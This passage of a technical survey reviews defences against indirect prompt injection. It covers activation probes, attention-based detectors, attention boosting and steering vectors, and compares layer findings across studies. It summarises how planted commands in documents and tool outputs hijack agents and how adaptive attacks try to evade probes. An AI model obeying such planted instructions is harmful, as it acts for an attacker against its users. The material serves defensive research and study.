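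One of their results is worth following up with probes. Training raised compliance from 84% to 95% when users contradicted the system message, and from 83% to 95% when they contradicted the developer. When the developer contradicted the system message, compliance stayed at 86%. If the model had learned to represent every source more clearly, that figure should probably have risen too. It may instead have learned to give less weight to anything that looks like a user's text, which would work in most deployments but wouldn't make it better at distinguishing system messages from developer messages.

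## Reading and adjusting a model's activations as a defence

A company can defend a finished model without retraining it or changing its architecture. It can read the model's activations during a request, so that software can raise an alarm before the model acts, or alter them to make the model follow the right instruction. Detectors do well on the attacks that researchers have collected, but the headline rates are poor evidence of how often they would raise false alarms in real traffic. Altering the activations has a more basic problem, because pushing a model to be more obedient may also make it obey the attacker more.

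### Finding instructions in retrieved text

A document that an assistant retrieves, such as a news article, should contain no instructions to the assistant. *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for such instructions. The researchers feed a document to Llama 3.1 8B and record the activation at the document's last token. They also pair the document with the reply "Sure" and compute gradients, which measure how the model's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. A small neural network then uses the activation and gradients to classify whether the document contains instructions.

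They tried every layer on validation data and picked layer 14 of 32. Accuracy rose until the middle layers, then fluctuated and generally fell. With only 200 training documents, the detector correctly classified 99.6% of new Wikipedia articles, some with an inserted instruction and some without. On news articles with instructions from another collection, it was right 96.9% of the time. The gradients added less than a percentage point to either figure, though they require an extra backward pass through the network. The method also worked with other chat models, with accuracy on the unfamiliar news articles ranging from 92.6% for a 1B Llama to 98.2% for Qwen 2.5 14B.

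Discarding every flagged document cut attack success against GPT-3.5 Turbo from 33.6% to 0.12%, so the model that screens documents doesn't have to be the model it protects. But a filter that discarded every document would cut attack success to 0%, so the false-alarm rate, the share of clean documents wrongly flagged, matters too. Wen and colleagues report overall accuracy but not this rate. Their 96.9% accuracy on 2,000 documents means 62 mistakes, so if half the documents were clean, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 6.2%.

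*PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports both false alarms and missed injections. Its detector is a linear probe on the last token of the same Llama model, at whichever layer does best on validation data. The paper illustrates the separation between clean and injected texts at layer 14. On average, the detector raised false alarms on 0.5% of clean texts and missed 1.4% of injected ones. It missed 6% and 2% of the attacks in two collections built by others.

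The agreement on layer 14 is weak evidence of a general pattern, because both teams used the same model and trained on similar data. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes on eight models to detect whether an agent had just read an injection. The best layer was 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B, 18 of 64 in Qwen3.5-27B and 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2, and came later in several others. Anyone deploying such a probe has to find the best layer for each model.

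### How many alarms are real

Even a very accurate detector mostly raises false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose 1 document in 1,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of clean documents. Then

$$P(\text{injected} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.001}{0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.09.$$

In a million documents, 990 alarms would be real and 9,990 false, so about 9% would be real. With Zou and colleagues' average error rates, the share would be about 16%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be real.

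A detector like this shouldn't block documents by itself, but it could work very well as a first filter. It would send only about 1.1% of documents to a slower check, such as a second language model. If the second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the detector's, about 91% of the documents flagged by both would contain injections. Their errors would probably overlap, though, since a page full of legitimate instructions could trigger both.

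### What a probe has learned

Dong and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979 on attacks, agent instructions and applications that were absent from training. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose each model's layer by its score on the same test set. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found a more serious problem with this kind of evaluation.

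Both teams used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications. Negative examples usually come from other moments in the same attacked runs, before or after the injection arrives. The positive and negative examples therefore differ in timing and length as well as in whether the agent has just read an attack. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier with no access to the model, using only seven numbers describing position in the conversation and text lengths. It reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98.

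They then tested probes on harmless cases from the same moment as each attack, and trained new probes with examples of the first two kinds below. These are the median false-alarm rates across six models, at the default threshold, in applications that the probes had seen in training:

| Harmless case | Usual training | Training with matched cases |
|---|---|---|
| Same moment, no injection | 80% | 17% |
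| Harmless notice in the attack's formatting | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% | 33% |

If 1% of tool outputs contained attacks, the usual probe would send 315,000 of every million outputs to the second check, while the new one would send 74,000. Kale and Vishwanath note that 1% is higher than researchers' estimates for web pages.

The choice of threshold matters a lot. With a threshold that flagged only 1% of normal outputs in the training applications, the new probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the usual probe. Most of that gain came from a better classifier rather than from the matched cases. In unfamiliar applications, the new probe caught 82% and the usual probe 80%. A simple filter based on word counts distinguished attacks from their clean counterparts about as well as the new probe, but it caught only 38% when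 the threshold was carried over to new applications. The case for reading activations therefore rests more on reusing computation the model already does, and on thresholds that transfer, than on activations containing information that the text lacks.

Shortcuts might also explain a disagreement about base models. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy fell to 69% on the news articles with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which they attribute to the model not having learned to respond to instructions. Dong and colleagues, however, got AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945 from two base Qwen models. A base model would still represent a conversation's length and position, so part of that success may not come from recognising an injection.

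Dong and colleagues' adaptive attacks also don't test the probes very hard, because neither attacker was optimising against the probes' scores. In one attack, a language model rewrote injections until they fooled the agent. In the other, the injected text asked the model not to encode its awareness of the attack. The probes still scored at least 0.956.

### Attention to the original instruction

*Attention Tracker* (2024) uses attention in place of activations. When an injection succeeds, some attention heads should look less at the user's instruction $I$ and more at the data $D$. In the form that Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, take from the published code, the focus score of head $h$ in layer $l$ is

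$$FS^{l,h} = \frac{A^{l,h}(I)}{A^{l,h}(I) + A^{l,h}(D)},$$

where $A^{l,h}(I)$ is the total attention from the last token to the instruction. The method doesn't pick a layer. It keeps any head whose focus drops by a wide margin in a set of synthetic attacks, averages the scores of those heads, and raises an alarm when the average is low.

A long document can lower this score without any attack. Suppose a head gives each of 20 instruction tokens 50 times the weight of a document token. Its focus score falls from 83% (1,000/1,200) with a 200-token document to 33% (1,000/3,000) with a 2,000-token one. This may be why, in tests by Zou and colleagues, the method raised false alarms on 98–99% of clean texts in two collections of long documents and on none in four of short ones.

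When Kawasaki and Lee tested the original method, it had an average AUROC of 0.97 on short prompts but 0.57 on AgentDojo. Their version weights every head by how well it separates clean from injected inputs. It reached 0.94 on AgentDojo when trained there, but only 0.62–0.65 when trained on other data. In Qwen2 1.5B, 42% of the heads attended more to the user's instruction during AgentDojo attacks, and the original method discards all of them. The AgentDojo data had just 51 examples, so the figures are imprecise, but the failure to transfer is consistent with the long-document results.

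The detectors so far judge a whole text, so the user can lose a useful page because of one planted sentence. Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, score each token by the attention it receives from the model's response. They smooth the scores over neighbouring tokens, classify the text as injected if it contains a long enough run of suspicious tokens, and delete the suspicious tokens. The agent can then continue with the remaining text, but it has to start responding before the detector can score any tokens.

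### Attacks that are present and attacks that work

A blatant injection may be easy to detect and also easy for the model to resist. Gupta and Tembey separated the two kinds of attack by whether the model went along with them, and compared each kind with the same harmless inputs:

| Detector (AUROC) | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues' probe | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
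| Dong and colleagues' probe | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| *Attention Tracker* | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

The probe from Zou and colleagues works best on the attacks that are least important to detect. The high scores for attention are consistent with its failure on AgentDojo, because these prompts explicitly mark the task and the external content. The comparison is flawed for Gemma because the researchers replaced 234 failed attacks with versions that worked, all strengthened by appending a directive to obey the embedded instruction. These make up 41% of Gemma's successful attacks and none of its failed ones, so a detector could be picking up the added directive. The share is only 7% for Qwen, whose results show much the same pattern.

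Predicting whether a model will follow an injection may require a different direction in the model's activations from the one used to detect the injection. Gupta and Tembey cite a 2026 study by Qin and colleagues in which a probe detected injections perfectly but predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of only 0.707. A probe trained on attack success reached 0.953.

Dong and colleagues looked at 634 turns in which their probe had correctly flagged an injection to Qwen3-8B. In 47% of them, the model's written reasoning identified the risk, but the model took no defensive action. In another 31%, the reasoning didn't mention the risk. Their remedy is to start the model's reasoning with a short passage about resisting injections whenever the probe's score exceeds 0.5, and for the next three turns. On difficult attacks, this reduced the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B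 and from 44% to 7% for gpt-oss-20b. Adding the passage at every turn protected Qwen3-8B about as well, but its success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 66% to 54%, compared with 69% when the probe triggered the passage. This is the most convincing use of a probe here, because a false alarm adds a few sentences of reasoning instead of removing a document.

### Boosting attention to an instruction

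Software can also change the attention weights directly. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, add a constant $B$ to the score of every instruction token, in all heads and layers. This multiplies the token's weight by $e^B$ before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. A head that gave the instruction a share $p$ of its attention now gives it

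$$p' = \frac{p\,e^B}{p\,e^B + 1 - p}.$$

With $B = 2.5$, a head that gives the instruction 30% of its attention rises to 84%, but one that gives it 0.1% rises only to 1.2%. Heads that barely attend to the instruction therefore change little, so the researchers see no need to select heads or layers. An earlier method, PASTA, changes only selected heads, and another, SpotLight, enforces a minimum share of attention.

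The paper also models a layer as a set of competing rules, $m$ from the instruction and $k$ from everything else. In that model, the boost multiplies the influence needed to override the instruction by

$$\frac{m\,e^B + k}{m + k}.$$

One instruction rule competing with four others would become about 3.2 times as hard to override at $B = 2.5$. But the user's question also competes for attention, and too large a boost makes the model neglect it. On 15 tasks with Llama 3 8B, the method matched or beat prompting, steering and the two earlier attention methods. The tasks covered topics such as emotion, persona, toxicity and truthfulness, but none of the six categories was prompt injection.

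### Steering towards a stated constraint

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, showed that a vector can partly replace a written constraint such as "answer in JSON". They built a steering vector in the usual way, at the last input token, and scaled it to a direction $u$ of length one. At every token they then added $c\,u$ at a single layer, with

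$$c = \bar z - x \cdot u,$$

where $x$ is the current activation and $\bar z$ is the average of $x^+ \cdot u$ over inputs $x^+$ that contain the constraint. After the addition, the activation's component along $u$ is exactly $\bar z$, so an activation that is already there gets no push.

When the prompt did not state the constraint, steering raised compliance from about 10% to about 30%. When the prompt did state it, steering still helped noticeably in two of four models. The researchers chose the layer separately for each constraint by testing replies to held-out requests and checking that the text stayed fluent. The vectors shown come from layer 16 for German, 18 for JSON and 28 for capital letters.

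He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAIF*, steer with sparse-autoencoder features instead. They count how often each feature switches on when an instruction is present and off when it is absent, across paraphrases and translations of the instruction, and add the 15 most responsive features to the last token's activation. They found the last layer critical for effective steering. Replies fully followed the instruction 23% of the time when it came after the text and 14% when it came before the text, where a system prompt usually goes.

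### Why the best layer differs

Middle layers worked best for detecting instructions in Llama, and layer-by-layer swaps suggest that models stop needing an instruction's own words well before the end. Yet He and colleagues steer best at the last layer. These results are compatible because the researchers chose their layers for different purposes. A detector needs a layer where a classifier can separate two kinds of input. A steering vector has to change the output, and adding $\alpha v$ to the final token at layer $\ell$ changes the score of a possible next token $y$ by roughly

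$$\alpha\, w_y \cdot v + (\text{effects through the layers above } \ell).$$

At the last layer only the first part remains, so steering there amounts to promoting particular words. That suits the tasks He and colleagues tested, which were translation, summarising and including a keyword. Some of their top features for translation into French promote words such as "French" and "France". A rule like "at most three sentences" has no obvious word to promote, so it would probably need steering at an earlier layer, where later layers can still plan the reply.

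The effect of an edit also depends on its position in the text. In tests on AgentDojo, Yu and colleagues edited activations along directions estimated from runs where the attacker hijacked the model and runs where the model resisted. Edits on the injected text or just before the agent's action reduced attack success, while edits at random positions did little. In longer Qwen runs, edits at a single position became less effective at later layers, but repeated edits and edits across the whole span still worked. One explanation is that by the later layers the attacker's command has already spread to other token positions, so editing one position doesn't remove it.

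### Obedience to whom

Suppose the developer wants the first opening in the earlier example, which scores 2, and an attacker wants the second, which scores 5. An intervention that adds 1 to both scores makes the model less likely to ignore both but doesn't change the odds between them. One that multiplies both by 1.5 widens the gap from 3 to 4.5 and cuts the developer's share from just under 5% to about 1%. A general push towards following instructions can therefore help an attacker whose command already scores higher. Steering towards one stated format is narrower, but it favours that format whoever asks for it, as happened when researchers tried to steer system–user conflicts.

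Software decides which tokens get an attention boost, so the boost can be specific to a source. If it covers only the system prompt, a command in a web page loses some of its share of attention, but so does the user's request. If the boost also covers the user's message, it strengthens anything the user has pasted in, including an email with a planted command. Developers could use a larger $B$ for the system prompt than for the user's message and no boost for tool output, which would be a hand-set version of gating attention by source.

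The equivalent for a steering vector would be to build it from pairs of prompts that contain the same two instructions with their sources swapped. Averaging over both arrangements would cancel the content of the instructions and leave mostly the effect of their source. To check that either kind of boost was specific to legitimate instructions, a study would have to measure obedience to both legitimate and injected instructions, and only obedience to the legitimate ones should rise.

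### In production

Detection is much further along in deployment than adjustment. Kale and Vishwanath, citing the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, report that Anthropic runs prompt-injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products. They also report that companies have run probes for other risks before larger classifiers and cut costs more than tenfold.

Public figures make it hard to tell how much the probes contribute to security. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2% succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying that attack success drops to about zero when the company combines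 the model's own training, injection probes and its coding tool's Auto Mode. That remark covers all three defences together, so it doesn't show what the probes would achieve alone.

Anthropic has also developed tools that translate activations into ordinary text, including the one in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Such a tool could in principle show that a model has detected an injection, even if no one has trained a probe for this.

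An outside test of a related Anthropic tool, the Jacobian lens, gives some reason for caution. The lens lists words that an activation inclines the model to say, and Gupta and Tembey trained a probe on its output to detect injections. On Gemma, the probe separated failed attacks from harmless text with an AUROC of 0.79, but for successful attacks it scored 0.52, barely better than guessing.

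## Whether findings from different studies can be combined

Most of the layer numbers from different papers can't be combined to show at what depth a model reads an instruction and at what depth it follows or overrides it. The studies examined different tokens, different instructions and different senses of "taking hold". Even where all of these match, the choice of classifier can change the estimated depth by more than a third of the network.

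### The main layer findings side by side

The relative depths below could be off by one layer, because some researchers number the first layer 0.

| Study | Model | Relative depth | Token position | Instruction | Measure | Meaning tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b and three others | All, from the early layers | Every token of the text | None (role tags only) | Role probe | Decodable (source) |
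| Wen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44 | Last token of a document | Command planted in an article | Classifier | Decodable (presence) |
| Zeng | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31 | Last token before the reply | System–user conflicts | Outcome probe | Decodable (outcome) |
| Balp-Straffon and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.44, 0.63 or 0.81 | Last token before the reply | System–user conflicts | Three outcome probes | Decodable (outcome) |
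| Balp-Straffon and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | 0.63 | First token of the reply | System–user conflicts | Outcome probe | Decodable (outcome) |
| Pola and Balasubramanian | Llama 3.1 8B | Varies by task | Instruction's key word | Look up a value or letter | Activation patching | Passed on |
| Sia and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | 0.44–0.56 | All tokens after the context | Translate, with examples | Context masking | Passed on |
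| Bigoulaeva and colleagues | OLMo-2 1B | 0.19 with 0.25 or 0.44 | Instruction's last token | Say whether an animal can fly | Patching into another run | Passed on |
| Usama and Chang | 14 smaller models | Half the layers for personas, 7% for safety rules | All input tokens | System prompts | CKA | Changes the processing |
| Balp-Straffon and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | Tokens of the reply | Four format conflicts | Steering | Determines the output |

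The most comparable results are from the outcome probes on Llama 3.1 8B. Although their prompts differed, both studies probed the last token before the reply to predict which instruction the model would follow. The layers they report still range from 10 to 26 of 32.

Some of that spread comes from how each team reduced a curve to a single layer. Zeng looked for the elbow, where the slope falls below a set fraction of its steepest value, while Balp-Straffon and colleagues took the peak. Suppose accuracy climbs steadily from 50% to 90% by layer 10, then rises slowly to 92% at layer 26. The elbow is at layer 10, the peak is at layer 26, and the step fit that Pola and Balasubramanian used to find onset layers would put the break at layer 6.

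The choice of classifier also affects where the peak appears. In Llama, the peaks from the three methods span 0.37 of the network's depth. With the mass-mean method alone, the peaks in Llama, Qwen 2.5 7B and gpt-oss-20b are at 0.81, 0.68 and 0.63, a span of only 0.18, even though the best token position also differed.

The three results at a depth of 0.44, two from probes and one from masking, measure different things: the best layer for spotting a command in a document, the peak of the weakest outcome probe, and the layer where translation into English stops needing its context. Middle layers are good for decoding many things. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) chose a layer at 0.44 in advance for three models. Averaged over their three concepts, probes at that layer came within 0.004 AUROC of the best layer in every model, and on a curve that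 flat the exact position of the peak means very little.

The masking and onset results are more alike, since both show when the network stops needing the original text. On the same prompts, the masking plateau should come no earlier than the onset. If later tokens have everything they need from the instruction by layer 14, swapping the key word at that layer can't change the answer. But the key word can become unnecessary before then if another token in the instruction has copied it.

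Rows at different positions are harder to combine. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained outcome probes at the last token of the system prompt in Qwen 2.5 7B and gpt-oss-20b, and these probes scored 0.47–0.53 at other positions, which is about chance. Rows at different layers can also be hard to combine. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes from early layers were wrong about 86% of the time on late layers in two models. That is far worse than guessing, so the same direction can have nearly the opposite meaning in later layers.

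Sampling error is usually a smaller problem than differences in method. Usama and Chang's confidence intervals for penetration depth are 0.019 wide on average, but moving their threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 raised the highest value by 27 points. Researchers sometimes choose a layer after seeing the results. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes steering Llama 3.3 70B at layer 33 because the results were better there than at layer 50, and acknowledges that this could introduce bias.

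### Llama 3.1 8B: a sequence or separate answers?

I don't think the Llama results form a sequence of an onset, a decision around layer 10, a chance to intervene at layer 12, and probe peaks at layers 14, 20 and 26.

The onset varies by task and was measured on prompts that contain no conflict and put the instruction after the facts. The appearance of layer 12 in both studies also gives little reason to combine their findings, because Zeng steered at that layer after finding that probes on the feed-forward output did best there, while Balp-Straffon and colleagues' pooled probes peaked elsewhere.

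The probes test whether the outcome can be predicted at a given layer, and the steering tests whether it can still be changed there. The outcome could be both predictable and changeable at layer 12 even if the network resolves the conflict at layer 25, or gradually across many layers.

To find out whether there is a sequence, researchers could run outcome probes and activation swaps on the same conflicts at the last token before the reply. If the probe became accurate at layer 10 but swaps changed the winner only from layer 18, the probe would be predicting an outcome that was not yet fixed at that token. If swaps also started changing the winner at layer 10, that layer would be a much better candidate for where the decision is made.

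### gpt-oss-20b: weak tags, but a system message that matters

Ye and colleagues found that tags had little influence on this model's role scores. Yet moving an instruction into the system message raised the model's compliance by 20 points (a System Authority Delta of +0.20). These results can be reconciled in at least three ways.

One possible explanation is that style cancels out in the conflict benchmark, because both of its instructions are plain commands. The role tests set a tag against a strong style, but in the benchmark even a weak tag could decide which instruction the model follows. In gpt-oss-120b, changing user tags to tool tags cut the odds of user over tool from about 23 to 1 to about 8 to 1, a factor of nearly 3. Raising compliance from 40% to 60% requires multiplying the odds of obeying by only 2.25, so a change as large as the one from the tags would be enough if it carried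 over fully to those odds, which nobody has shown.

Another explanation is position, since text at the very start gets a high system score even without tags. Position is probably not the whole explanation, because in format tasks the system message still had an advantage in the gpt-oss models when Laddha and colleagues put the same policy at the start of either message.

The role probes may also have missed the relevant signal, because they didn't cover the developer role and a tag could act along a direction they don't measure.

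The first reading seems somewhat more likely, because role scores were moderately good at predicting which side this model would follow. Compliance can also depend on wording. Describing the system configuration as locked and above any user input raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance by 27 points over the plain wording, but had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B. This fits the finding that plain declarations of a role can shift role scores.

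A decisive test would keep an instruction's words and position fixed, change only its tag (including the developer tag), and record role scores and compliance for each prompt. If scores and compliance rose together, a small tag effect would be a good explanation. If compliance rose while the scores stayed flat, the probes would be failing to measure something that affects compliance. If neither changed until the instruction was moved further from the start, position would be the better explanation.

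### From location to remedy

Even a correct location might not be the best place for a repair. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, the model completes a sentence about the location of the Space Needle with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Noise added to the tokens of "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. Restoring the clean activation $v$ at token $t$ and layer $\ell$ then has the effect

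$$p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noised prompt},\, v_{t,\ell}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noised prompt}).$$

A large tracing effect suggests that $v_{t,\ell}$ carries the fact. The researchers used an editing method called ROME, which changes one feed-forward matrix, to make the model give a false answer. Across 652 facts, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual layer for editing, and close to zero at most others. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

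Those two percentages exaggerate the contrast because ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variation was therefore between the last layer and the rest, which left little for tracing to explain. But the conclusion still holds across five versions of the editing problem and four editing methods, where the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that builds up at others. They also caution that they tested only short factual prompts.

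Later results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers two models that fill in masked text over several rounds. In both models, tracing agreed closely with two other ways of locating facts, with rank correlations of at least 0.90. Tracing also closely matched the best layers for editing in one model (0.98), but matched them much less closely in the other (0.33). So a fact's location can be reliable and still be a poor guide to where to edit.

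Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, make the best case for using location to choose what to edit. They edited the layers that retrieve a fact, such as an athlete's sport, instead of the components with the largest effect on the output. Their edits held up better when the question was rephrased as multiple choice or the model was retrained on half of the edited facts. Editing components chosen by their effect on the output often did no better than updating the whole model. For system prompts, the equivalent would be to edit the layers that identify where text came from, which researchers haven't yet located, and to test the repair on new attacks.

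A successful repair at a particular layer is weak evidence that the problem was there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, edited 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model to make it more truthful. With simple steering vectors, heads chosen by probes did much better than random ones. Once the researchers optimised the edits, random heads often did just as well. Of 24 randomly chosen heads edited one at a time, five worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model, and none of those five had high probe accuracy.

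Probes are also an unreliable guide to steering. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions of the form

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0),$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activations with and without a concept, $\Sigma$ is their ordinary spread and $I$ is the identity matrix. A large $\lambda$ gives the plain difference in means, and a small one gives something like the mass-mean direction. They matched the side effects on neutral text, so no direction could win just by disturbing the model more. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference in means as the best probing directions. One of their three models was Llama 3.1 8B, so the mass-mean direction's failure to steer system–user conflicts looks like part of a general pattern.

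The best layer for probing can also differ from the best layer for steering. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, steered emotion in three models that handle text, sound and images. The best steering layers were between 0.48 and 0.74 of the way up, while the best probing layers ranged from 0.29 to 1.00. Their headline gap of 26 times compares steering at four layers together (+0.55) with steering at the best probing layer alone (+0.02). Steering at a single middle layer gave +0.15, so the gap between single layers is about 7 times, and the confidence interval for that middle layer just includes zero. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), the best probing and steering layers differed in one diffusion model but were the same in another with the same architecture and a different training objective.

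A failed intervention at one layer is also weak evidence that the layer is unimportant. *Stories in Space* (2026) reports that steering at a single layer faded within a few layers, while steering a range of layers reached the output. Comparing layers at one fixed steering strength can also favour the wrong layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, *CLaS-Bench* (2026) found that strong steering badly damaged coherence at early layers but not at late ones.

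Testing a weak version of an intervention may be the most practical way to predict how the full version will turn out. *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026) found that the response to a weak version was the best predictor in three models, and that location added little to the predictions.

### Larger models, longer prompts and agents

Most of the evidence from inside models comes from single-turn tests with short prompts on open models of at most 120 billion parameters. The onset experiments used one-word answers and no written reasoning. Usama and Chang compared activations only while the model processed the prompt and question, before it wrote anything. Even among their 17 models, a relative depth found in one doesn't reliably apply to another, since the steepest change came near the bottom in some and near the top in others.

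Findings about what a model encodes may carry over to other models better than findings about how to change its behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker moved directions between models using a linear map fitted on neutral text. The probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance. Steering directions kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 pairs, though nine pairs were inconclusive by the researchers' own criteria.

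Some behavioural evidence comes from larger models. When Ye and colleagues added imitation reasoning to harmful requests, the attack succeeded 17–52% of the time against the GPT-5 family and 74–92% of the time against GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2 and MiniMax-M2, all open models with well over 120 billion parameters. Across the six OpenAI models in the main test, rewriting the same argument in a different style cut success from 61% to 10%. So style mattered in those models too, but nobody has run role probes on the closed ones, and the success rates are probably out of date.

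Extended reasoning makes the idea of a decision layer less useful. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning runs through all its layers about 1,000 times before it answers, and each pass can attend to conclusions from earlier ones. The model might resolve a conflict between instructions at the 400th token, and then no layer at the last prompt token would contain the decision.

In agents, software outside the network also affects whether a rule holds. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes a three-stage permission system in Anthropic's Claude Code. The system blocks background sub-agents from taking actions that would normally need the user's approval. A rule against deleting files could therefore hold even if the model tried to delete one. This makes a product's compliance rate poor evidence of what happens in the model's layers.

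### One experiment for all the measures

A joint experiment could use Llama 3.1 8B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-31B, which range from the lowest System Authority Delta to the highest. Each prompt would contain two conflicting instructions, and a program would check which one the model followed. The researchers would adjust the task until, for each pair of instructions, the model sometimes followed the system's and sometimes the user's. They would also independently vary the tags, style and position of the system's instruction, placing it near token 20 or token 2,000. They would test every conflict both at the start of a conversation and after eight exchanges.

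They would then apply every measure at every layer and at the same positions: the instruction's key word, the last token of the system prompt, the last token of the user's request, the last token before the reply, and the 1st and 50th tokens of the reply. The measures would be:

- Probes for the instruction's content, its source and the outcome, each against a baseline that knows the prompt's features and their combinations.
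- Swaps between runs with opposite outcomes, at single layers and at pairs of layers, since layers may work only in combination.
- Masking of the system prompt from each layer upward.
- CKA together with the size of the raw change, because CKA misses a uniform shift.
- Steering at several strengths, with matched side effects and random vectors for comparison.

To compare the resulting curves, the researchers would need one rule for all of them, such as the first layer at which a curve reaches half its maximum. They could then split each relative depth $d$ into contributions from the model, the measure, the position and the instruction:

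$$d = \mu + a_{\text{model}} + b_{\text{measure}} + c_{\text{position}} + e_{\text{instruction}} + \text{error}.$$

If $b$ and $c$ varied much more than $a$ and $e$, a claim like "the instruction takes hold at layer 12" would mostly reflect the method used. If all three models showed the same order, with the source of the text becoming readable first, swaps changing which instruction wins at a later layer, and the outcome becoming predictable last, that would be good evidence of a sequence. If the depths moved as the prompt or conversation grew, depths measured on short prompts would be a poor guide to agents. The source probes and swaps would also help designers choose between marking the source of text more clearly and training the model to use a signal it already has.

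The last step would be to repeat the test by Hase and colleagues with instructions instead of facts. The researchers would add a source signal at one layer at a time and check whether any of the earlier curves predicted which layer gave the most protection against an adaptive attacker. The predictors tested should include the response to weak steering, which did well for facts. If no curve predicted the gain in protection, designers would do better to choose the layer by trial and error.
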